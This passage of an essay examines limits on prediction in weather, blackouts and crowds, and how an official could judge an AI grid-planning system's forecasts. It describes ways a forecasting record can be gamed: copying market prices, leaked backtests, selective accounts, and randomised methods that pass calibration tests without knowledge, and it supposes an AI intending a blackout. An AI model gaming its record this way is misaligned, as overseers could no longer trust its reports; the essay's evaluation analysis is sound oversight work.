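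To estimate the intrinsic limit, Zhang and colleagues ran the European weather centre's model 20 days forward from six dates, ten times from each date. The starting states varied by about as much as the errors in current measurements. They then repeated the runs with variations a tenth as large, and useful forecasts lasted up to five days longer. Even with nearly perfect starting states, one run from December 2015 forecast extreme cold over most of the United States after 15 days, when the real temperatures were normal or slightly warm. Zhang told Penn State that the limit was about two weeks on average. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments, and *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) answered them.

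The idea of a firm limit depends on diminishing returns from precision. The pinball machine doesn't have them, since each fivefold gain in precision lets us predict one more bounce. In the atmosphere, the standard view is that smaller disturbances grow faster, so each gain adds less time than the one before. If every tenfold improvement added half as many days as the previous one, even perfect measurements would add only twice as many days in total as the first improvement.

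Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a weather model trained on past weather records. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to make the forecast fit better. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 cases, which they fitted over 32 days, the forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 27.5 days.

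Nobody could make these forecasts in advance, because the adjustments require knowing the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim claim that starting states exist from which the model can follow the real atmosphere for a month. If small disturbances wiped out all useful information in two weeks, we wouldn't expect such states to exist.

But the adjustments might correct faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measured weather. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the adjusted states to another model, Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's error fell by only 21% at four days, when the benefit was greatest, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast.

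In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. The ten-day error fell by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting states. When they adjusted the model separately for each day of the forecast, the error fell by 87%. Since such different corrections fit the past about equally well, a good fit doesn't show which correction is right. They now say they are less sure that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, because some of the fit may be overfitting.

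Machine-learned models may also be poor tools for measuring the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny disturbances grow explosively in physics-based simulations but not in these models. They attribute this to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps stays skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps, in which small disturbances grow much faster, stays skilful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so some of its extra error may have accumulated over those steps. But experiments with a simpler mathematical system, in which the team controlled exactly what the training data contained, showed the same trade-off.

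Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about 10³⁰ years of data. Today's models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day with closely matching weather, which is not how neural networks work. An official who hears that something is unpredictable should therefore ask whether the limit comes from the event or from one way of forecasting it.

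The limit also depends on what is being predicted. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a model that ignores fine detail and forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather, which remain partly predictable beyond two weeks. The model was about as skilful as the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts, and did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A system that is certain whether it will rain at 3 pm six weeks from now is almost certainly overconfident, but a forecast of a warmer month than usual may be well founded.

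### Blackouts

Blackouts have no accepted equivalent of the two-week limit, but their sizes follow a rough pattern. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) analysed 15 years of North American records and found that blackout sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that large blackouts become rarer with size much more slowly than they would under a normal distribution.

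Suppose the official faces a 1 in 100 chance on any evening of a blackout that costs €10 million, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that costs €100 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that costs €1 billion. Each kind adds €100,000 to the expected cost of an evening, so the rarest accounts for a third of the total. But a record of 1,000 evenings has a 90% chance of containing no billion-euro blackout. A system that learned only from such a record could forecast common blackouts very well and still miss a third of the expected cost.

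So far the official has treated the cost of a blackout as a known €100 million. If blackout sizes have a heavy tail, the cost could be as hard to forecast as the probability. The pattern of sizes helps with planning over many years because it shows roughly how often to expect a large blackout, but it doesn't show whether tonight's plan would lead to one.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows why it is hard to say what was foreseeable. On its page *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, calls the incident exceptional and unprecedented because that type of sequence had never before led to a blackout in the continental European grid. The expert panel that investigated it concluded in its final report (ENTSO-E, 2026) that many interacting factors caused the blackout.

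Past frequencies would have been a poor guide to the Iberian blackout, because the continental grid had no earlier blackout of this type. The lack of precedent doesn't make the event irreducibly uncertain. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), the panel made 23 recommendations and considered them easy to implement because the technology already exists. Engineers evidently understood the weaknesses well enough to have remedies available.

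The panel's findings don't establish that someone should have seen the blackout coming. Knowing that a grid has a weakness is much easier than knowing that it will fail on a particular Monday, and an investigator who already knows the outcome can easily pick out the factors that mattered. A system with good models of the grid might have warned that the risk was unusually high, but the panel's published conclusions don't show whether it could have put the chance of a blackout that day at 1% or 50%.

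### Crowds

Crowds can be very predictable in some ways and very unpredictable in others. For the *Nature* paper *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed thousands of people packed into a square at the San Fermín festival in Pamplona. Once the crowd was dense enough, hundreds of people at a time began to move together in roughly circular paths, although nobody was leading them. Each circuit took about 18 seconds. The paper explains the motion with a physical model that requires no information about what any individual wants or intends.

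They found similar motion in footage from the start of the deadly crush at the 2010 Love Parade in Germany, and suggest that watching for it could give organisers an early warning. People in a tightly packed crowd have few choices about how to move, so physical forces explain much of what happens. A forecaster with good cameras could therefore forecast the crowd's movement well, even without predicting what any one person will do next.

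Prediction becomes much harder when people can copy each other. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited about 14,000 people to listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. Others, each assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

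The eight worlds began under the same conditions but ended with different hits. The songs most popular among people who saw no download counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Early downloads depended partly on luck, and they attracted more downloads. Even a forecaster who knew everyone's taste in music perfectly couldn't have predicted which song would win in a particular world.

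This experiment measures a limit on predictability more directly than most, because the researchers ran it eight times from the same starting conditions. The differences between the worlds show how much those conditions leave undetermined. The official can't rerun an evening in the city this way. Even in the experiment, the limit applies only to forecasts made at the start, and someone who had seen the first few hundred downloads could have predicted the outcome considerably better.

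On the evening of the grid plan, the official may therefore face both kinds of crowd. The system might accurately forecast how the crowd in a full square will move, or how much electricity 50,000 people will use. But if a rumour or a popular video could send people to one square rather than another, the system might be unable to predict which one until they started to move.

### How much room is left above the best human forecasters?

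No equations tell us the limit on how accurately elections, wars and other world events can be predicted, so people have tried to infer it from the best forecasts so far. The results of forecasting tournaments suggest that AI systems are approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters, so if the limit is low, these systems will soon stop improving.

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to Daniel Reeves, who thinks forecasts may be close to the limit of their accuracy. Reeves relies on a 2010 study he co-authored, which compared forecasts of sports results and film takings. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. If thousands of people with money at stake can barely beat a simple formula, perhaps most of the remaining uncertainty is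 irreducible.

Alexander gives about 70% odds that AI systems will go far beyond the best humans, and he questions what the small percentages mean. For sports, a model given only which team was playing at home did nearly as well as the others. Adding both teams' win-loss records improved its score by 0.8 percentage points, and the market scored another 0.4 points higher. The market's advantage was half the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. An improvement that looks tiny on this scale can still reflect a lot of useful information.

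Sports are also an odd place to look for a general limit, because leagues deliberately make teams evenly matched. The 2010 study addressed this objection by looking separately at American football games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records, which made up 37% of the data. The market's advantage over the model that used team records was still small. Alexander remains unconvinced, because forecasters beat simple baselines by much more on world events. Professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat one by 0.13 points of Brier score, while the gap in the sports data was 0.04. Some of this difference may reflect easier questions, but it shows that the sports figure can't serve as a ceiling for world events.

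Reeves's inference has another problem. Several methods may perform about equally well because they have reached a limit, or because they all use the same information. Before anyone filmed crowds and measured their movement, every method of forecasting the oscillations at San Fermín would have failed for lack of that data.

Alexander tries to estimate the ceiling with three rough comparisons, which he calls anchors. On his scale, an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with one of the best records known, scores between 40 and 50. Each anchor assumes that the best possible AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it.

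| The remaining improvement is as large as | Best possible score | Average probability for an event that does happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| The gain from ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| The gain from human to computer chess | 85 | 62% |

Superforecasters are people with a measured record among the best in forecasting tournaments.

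The anchors are weak evidence, as Alexander partly admits. He describes some of the conversions as napkin calculations that relied increasingly on AI, and the scale is roughly logarithmic, so equal distances don't represent equal gains in accuracy. Samotsvety also reported its own results, which matters a great deal for the chess anchor because it estimates the remaining room for improvement as three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals. That estimate is 45 points if Samotsvety scores 50, but only 15 if it scores 40, as a reviewer suggested.

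A more basic weakness is that none of the anchors comes from the events themselves. We can't infer from the size of an advance in chess how much information about next year's wars is available today. The anchors do show how much the answer can vary under assumptions that all sound reasonable. Alexander also notes that averages across world events hide large differences between questions. Whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 might be fairly predictable to someone who understood AI and economics extremely well, while a single football game might not be predictable to anyone.

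### What an official can do with a ceiling

A ceiling on predictability lets the official reject some claims without checking the system's track record. If the system reports 99% confidence in a forecast of the exact wind speed over the city in 40 days' time, that figure is far too high. The official can also reject high confidence in a plan that works only if a long series of unpredictable events goes exactly right.

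A ceiling can also help an investigator decide whether the system intended a blackout. In the earlier calculation, a system that could cause a blackout with 90% reliability had a 48% probability of having intended it. Now suppose the system acted once, three weeks earlier, and its action could have caused a blackout only in particular weather. If the limits of forecasting mean that its reliability was at most 2%, the same calculation gives at most about a 2% probability that it intended the blackout. The investigator doesn't need to know how good the system's forecasts were to reach this conclusion, but must rule out later adjustments by the system.

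For most decisions, though, the official needs to know how far below the ceiling the system is. Anna and Ben forecast overloads on the same evenings, so the same ceiling applied to both. If the best possible Brier score on those evenings were 0.03, the official couldn't work out Anna's 0.090 or Ben's 0.0644 from it.

A limit on predictability mainly limits resolution. The system's 1% could be well calibrated, as Anna's 10% was, even if nobody can foresee individual blackouts. The system could also be badly wrong about something easy to predict. Astronomers can calculate the time of an eclipse many years in advance, but a particular system may not have the data to do it.

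## What does a record of past forecasts prove?

The official could ask for the grid system's earlier forecasts and compare them with what happened. Researchers test AI forecasters this way, though mostly on elections, prices and other public events rather than power grids. On public events, the best AI systems now seem to do about as well as very good human forecasters, but the evidence is weaker than it appears.

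### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that scores AI systems on new questions once the answers are known. Software writes half the questions from templates about published data series, such as share prices. The other half come from platforms where people forecast or bet on questions such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at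 least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. This doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a test with very few questions would also fail to separate a good forecaster from a bad one.

Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024. So to compare them with current AI systems, the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions those systems face now, and it warns that the estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

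Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. Its FutureEval tournaments match ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, which Metaculus picks by their results on other questions. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points a question.

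The points measure the probability each team gave to what happened, on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to one team giving the right answer a 50.13% chance and the other giving it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, which is equivalent to 50% against 41%.

The summer gap of 0.26 had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about three points. The professionals could therefore be six points better than the bots or six points worse, so the result is not strong evidence that the teams are equal. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

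AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, they came first, second and fifth in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and the questions look only about four months ahead. Entrants also earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, which favours a bot that can check the news at all hours. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI forecasters are now nearly as good as the best human forecasters, but compares their tournament successes to exhibition results. He works with Preseen, a company whose AI competes in these contests, so he has no obvious reason to play down their results.

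Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes claims that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters do. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, points out that superforecasters and the newer AI models have not answered any of the same ForecastBench questions. He wants a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring for both. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, notes that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's clients need forecasts that cover a range of outcomes.

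These are good reasons to distrust a small gap on ForecastBench in either direction, but they aren't evidence that superforecasters are still ahead. Good Judgment also says Metaculus's professionals lead the bots "by a large margin". That was true in mid-2025, but by spring 2026 the lead had shrunk to 1.25 points.

A record also reflects the whole system, including its search tools and its way of combining forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 post that Hatch was answering, noted that ordinary models such as GPT and Claude still performed far below the professionals in May without specialised forecasting software. If the grid operator replaces the model or changes the data it receives, the old record no longer describes the system in use.

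### How many questions does a verdict need?

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one of them has a Brier score that is 0.01 better in the long run. On any single question the difference will usually be much larger than 0.01, and it can go either way. If the true average gap is δ and the difference varies from question to question with standard deviation σ, the number of questions needed to detect the gap is about

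n = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. For σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, detecting the gap takes about 800 questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that an AI system would need about 350 forecasts to show that it beats a prediction market's Brier score by 0.02, and roughly four times as many to show a lead of 0.01. Anna and Ben, who forecast overloads on the city's network, have Brier scores that differ by 0.0256, and about 260 evenings would be enough to tell them apart.

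The formula assumes that questions are independent, but ten questions about one election may all depend on the same surprise. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, each group provides only as much information as 2.7 independent questions. Detecting the gap of 0.01 would then take nearly 3,000 questions instead of 800.

It also assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions, so that a hard question worsens both scores. If they answer different questions, one may get an easier set. Suppose each forecaster's Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would then require about 6,300 questions from each forecaster.

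ForecastBench reduces this problem by comparing each forecast with the market price for the same question, but the human sample is still small. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, found that the superforecasters' score on those questions comes from 57 questions that 39 people answered once. Their Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.0220 better. The difference between them is 0.0047, and the confidence intervals that Dominus gives imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so Cassi's lead could easily be luck.

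Good Judgment's own evidence has the same weakness. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system did no better than the market at forecasting US interest-rate decisions, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on them. The US central bank makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so a test that starts in November 2024 covers only about fourteen by July 2026. Before one of them, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was better than the market's by less than 0.01.

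### Leaked answers and selected questions

Developers can avoid waiting months for outcomes by running a backtest, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. The Hindustan Times reports that start-ups use snapshots of old data to run their bots on the same questions as often as they like, which wouldn't work with people because they would remember the answers.

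The answers can leak into a backtest in several ways. A language model's training data may describe the event. A search tool may return an article edited after the event. The choice of question can also hint at the answer, since few people would ask whether an obscure substation failed on 3 March unless something had happened there.

A few leaked answers can make a comparison unreliable. If a system has a true Brier score of 0.15 but scores perfectly on one question in ten because the answers leaked, its measured score falls to 0.135. That improvement is larger than the gap that takes 800 questions to detect. Asking more questions won't remove this error, because every leak lowers the score.

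The optimiser's curse also applies to repeated backtests. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a bot on 100 questions, all the versions are equally good, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 per question. On average, the best version's mean score will beat the true average by 0.019, and the developer may publish only that result.

Anyone who chooses the questions can also make a record look better or worse. In Dominus's data, half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Most competent forecasters do well on questions that are nearly settled, so an excellent average may be weak evidence of how they handle open ones. A grid system could earn an excellent record on quiet evenings and still underestimate the risk when there is a crowd.

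The official also needs a record of forecasts about plans the system itself selected, because of the optimiser's curse. ForecastBench and Metaculus can't supply one, since their questions are mostly about events the forecaster doesn't influence.

### Copied prices

On ForecastBench's market questions, the prompt normally includes the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. According to Good Judgment, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

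Dominus calculated how well a pure copier would score. The scores below use ForecastBench's Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and a forecaster that always says 50% gets 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copier of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024 forecasts) | 75.6 |
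| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models improved greatly when they saw the market price but would have done even better by just repeating it. Dominus reports that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts did significantly worse than the market. That comparison is slightly unfair, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which no forecaster had in the prompt. However, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

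Copying the market price can be reasonable, because it may be the best information available, and the superforecasters saw it too. A close match also doesn't prove copying, because good forecasters with the same information should often agree. But a record that depends on market prices is weak evidence about forecasts where no market exists. Nobody trades contracts on whether tonight's grid plan will cause a blackout, so the official would learn more from a system's score without the price. Without it, the baseline models barely beat a coin flip, but they are much simpler than the leading systems.

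The index can also mislead. Good Judgment reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts were the same ones from 2024. Dominus traces the drop to how ForecastBench rescales scores as new questions enter the pool. An official who saw only the two published scores might think the superforecasters had become worse.

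### Profit

Developers sometimes offer trading profits as evidence of accuracy. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch grew a $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi by 6% in about three months by betting when its AI's forecasts differed from the market price. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that profit depends on timing, bet size and willingness to take risks as well as accuracy. A trader can make money even with forecasts worse than the market's. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the market price implies 60%, and a bot says 90%. The bot buys contracts at 60 cents that pay a dollar if the event happens, and gains 10 cents on each one on average. Its forecast is twice as far from the true probability as the market's, but it still profits because the true probability is higher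 than the price implies.

A bot can also forecast well without profiting. If market prices are accurate and the bot agrees with them, it has nothing to gain by trading. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also cite an experiment in which six AI models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost 16% to 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket, another prediction market, averaged about 1%. Accuracy alone can hardly explain such a large difference.

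A very large gain should be compared with the results of everyone who tried. Turning $35 into $1.94 million takes about 16 doublings. If a million traders with no skill each staked everything on 16 fair coin flips in a row, about 15 would win every flip. The developer's return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and people heard about it because it was extreme. It may well reflect skill, but a complete list of the bets, with their sizes and prices, would be much better evidence than the final balance.

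### Committing to forecasts in advance

A forecaster can rule out some of these faults by committing to its forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In Foresight Arena, a benchmark by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, each system first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from its forecasts and a secret random number. The code doesn't reveal the forecasts, but changing them would produce a different code. After the deadline, the system publishes the forecasts and the secret number so anyone can check that they match the code.

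More simply, the grid operator could send each evening's forecasts to a regulator before the plan starts. Either method stops people from rewriting a forecast after the event. It also prevents the leaks that ruin backtests, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. The hash also stops competitors from copying each other's forecasts before the deadline.

Committing to a forecast doesn't stop a system from copying market prices. Foresight Arena accounts for copying by subtracting the system's Brier score from the market's, so a system that repeats the market price on the day of the deadline scores zero.

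Selection is also a problem, because the organiser still chooses the questions and a company can still choose which record to advertise. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that nobody can report a record on their system selectively, but this applies only to a single account, and anyone may register. A company could open 1,024 accounts that guess at random. On ten questions with even odds, one account on average would get all ten right, and the company could present that account as its forecaster.

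The official can prevent this by requiring every forecast the system makes from a fixed date onwards. Even then, nobody would find out what a rejected plan would have done, and a system could pass some calibration tests without knowing anything about the events.

### Rare events

When disasters are rare, even a complete and accurate record may be too short to support any useful conclusion. Suppose the system has run n plans without a blackout. If each plan independently has a risk p of causing one, the chance of no blackouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the risk.

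| Claim about the risk per plan | Clean evenings needed | Time with one plan each evening |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 150 | 5 months |
| Below 1% | 300 | 10 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8,200 years |

The grid plan breaks even at a 2% risk, so 150 evenings without a blackout would support approving plans like it. But if the true risk is 1%, as the system claims, the chance of 150 such evenings in a row is only 22%, so an accurate system would usually fail this test. If one blackout occurred, the official would need about 240 evenings in total to support the same claim.

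In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing can't certify very high reliability in software. Under the 3/n rule, a target of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years. Any update to the software would restart the count, unless the engineers could show that it didn't change the risk.

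A clean record is a weak guide to the future for anyone who has no other evidence. Suppose the official initially treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean evenings, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is almost exactly 50% for 3,000 evenings. An engineer may reasonably be much more confident, because relay tests and physical models of the grid suggest the risk is small. But most of that confidence comes from the tests and models, so the official should examine those as carefully as the record.

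### When pooling helps

The official could get more data by grading forecasts of many different rare events together. If the system gives each of 500 components a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given evening, it makes 10,000 such forecasts in 20 evenings, and there should be about ten failures if the forecasts are accurate. Fifty failures would be a clear sign that the system's small probabilities are too low.

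Pooling forecasts of component failures and blackouts helps us judge the blackout forecasts only if the system makes similar errors about both. Suppose it gives a 0.1% chance to each of 10,000 events, 9,000 component failures and 1,000 blackouts. Ten of the events happen, as many as it predicted. If all ten are blackouts, their true rate is about 1%, ten times the forecast, but the pooled record doesn't show this error.

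Something similar seems to happen on real forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An official with a pooled record should therefore split it by type of event and check whether the results differ for the types closest to blackouts.

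Pooling the same event across many places is usually safer. A hundred cities running the same system would collect 3,000 evenings in a month. But a single heatwave could strain all their grids at once, and the official would learn very little about how the system copes with extreme heat from a month without one. The official would need many cities that together cover the conditions that matter.

The operator can also split the blackout into steps that happen more often. Suppose a blackout requires a line to overload, which happens on 1 evening in 20, and a relay to fail during the overload, which happens 1 time in 50. The combined risk is 1 in 1,000, and the operator can check each step with far fewer than 3,000 evenings. But the relay's failure rate has to be measured during real overloads. If the operator tests the relay under light loads and finds a rate of 1 in 50, but heavy loads raise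 it to 1 in 5, the true risk of a blackout is 1 in 100.

Language models have a far larger record than any of these, because developers grade them on huge numbers of predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In late 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that AI companies use this record to compare their models and agree on common limits to development. Log-perplexity is the average logarithmic score on those predictions, and lower is better. On OpenAI's code, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

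OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that it leaves out the large gains from letting a model reason step by step. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly, although almost three years separate them. Researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model with low perplexity is good at predicting what people write, but people can be wrong. If engineers habitually write "1%" in their reports when the true risk of a blackout is 5%, the model that best predicts their reports will also output 1%.

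## Can a system pass a forecasting test without knowing anything?

A system can deliberately produce a long record of calibrated forecasts without knowing anything about the events it forecasts, so such a record is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears. In *Calibration and Expert Testing*, Olszewski (2015) surveys the economic research on forecasters who want to pass a test, a subject he calls "strategic hypothesis testing". The survey starts from a surprising result: a forecaster who knows only how the test works can often pass it.

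### Calibration from bookkeeping

In a 1998 paper, the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the first version.

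The randomness is essential. Suppose an opponent knows the forecaster's method and can overload a line at will. If the method isn't random, the opponent can work out tonight's forecast in advance and cause an overload whenever the forecast is below 50%, and only then. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster picks at random between two nearby figures, the opponent can't know which one the forecaster will state.

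*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple method. For each figure it may state, the forecaster keeps a running gap, the number of overloads that followed that figure minus the number the figure predicted. If some figure has a gap of zero, the forecaster states it. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring figures, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one, and picks one at random, with chances inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

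Here is how this works for a forecaster that may say only 0%, 50% or 100%. The gaps are those before each evening's forecast.

| Evening | Gap at 0% | Gap at 50% | Gap at 100% | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | Overload |
| 2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 100% | Quiet |
| 3 | 0 | +0.5 | −1 | 0% | Overload |
| 4 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 50% (drawn with a 2/3 chance, against 1/3 for 100%) | Quiet |
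| 5 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | |

On the first three evenings at least one figure has no gap, and the forecaster may choose any such figure. On the fourth evening every figure has a gap. The gap at 50% is half the size of the gap at 100%, so the forecaster is twice as likely to choose 50% as 100%. The quiet evening that follows cancels the gap at 50%, and the forecaster says 50% again.

None of these forecasts uses any information about the evening it is for. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting", because the forecaster looks only at its own past errors.

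An example with finer steps, of 10%, shows why the method works. Suppose 20% has a gap of +2 and 30% has a gap of −1. The forecaster then says 20% with probability one third and 30% otherwise. An overload would widen the gap if the forecast was 20% and narrow it if the forecast was 30%. A quiet evening would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the good and bad effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not there is an overload. Foster and Hart show that with a slight variant of this rule, the average error in the long run is at most half the distance between neighbouring figures, which is 5 percentage points here.

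An official can't identify such a forecaster by demanding good calibration early, because an honest forecaster can take about as long to become well calibrated. Hart proves that a forecaster with no knowledge can keep its expected average error to 1/N after N³ evenings, or 10 percentage points after 1,000 evenings and 1 point after a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a forecaster that knows them and rounds them to N different figures also needs roughly N³ evenings to get its error that low, because luck makes the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities.

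The official could also ask for more than overall calibration. If quiet evenings and overloads alternate, a forecaster that always gives a 50% chance of overload is calibrated, even though the pattern is obvious. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes tests that check calibration separately on chosen evenings, such as every second evening or every evening after an overload. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a single forecasting method can eventually pass every test of this kind that a computer could run.

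A forecaster may have to learn something useful to pass the stricter tests, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the 200 evenings on which Ben said 42% were all crowded, and overloads happen on 42% of crowded evenings and 2% of others. A forecaster that starts with no knowledge but tracks outcomes separately for crowded evenings will end up saying about 42% on those and 2% on the rest, and will then forecast as well as Ben.

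It can do this only while the rates stay stable. If the city then has a crowd twice as large as any before, the books will contain nothing about a crowd that size. Foster and Vohra say calibration guarantees that forecasts will match past outcomes when we look back from some distant date, but the official needs forecasts that match future outcomes.

### Sandroni's theorem

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. Its theorem covers any test that is scored after a fixed number of evenings using only the system's forecasts and the outcomes. Whatever process produces the outcomes, the test must also give a forecaster that states the true probabilities at least a 1 − ε probability of passing. For any such test, a forecaster that knows the test but nothing about the process can use a randomised method that passes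 with a probability of at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes.

A forecaster can pass a fair test that lasts one evening without knowing anything. Suppose the official fails any forecaster that gave what happened a probability below 5%. This test is fair because a forecaster that states the true probability fails at most 5% of the time. But a forecaster can always pass it by saying 50%. Over many evenings, saying 50% every time would fail most sensible tests, and it isn't obvious that any other method would let a forecaster that knows nothing pass them.

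Sandroni's proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who chooses a method, and an opponent, who chooses the process that produces the overloads. The forecaster wins by passing the test.

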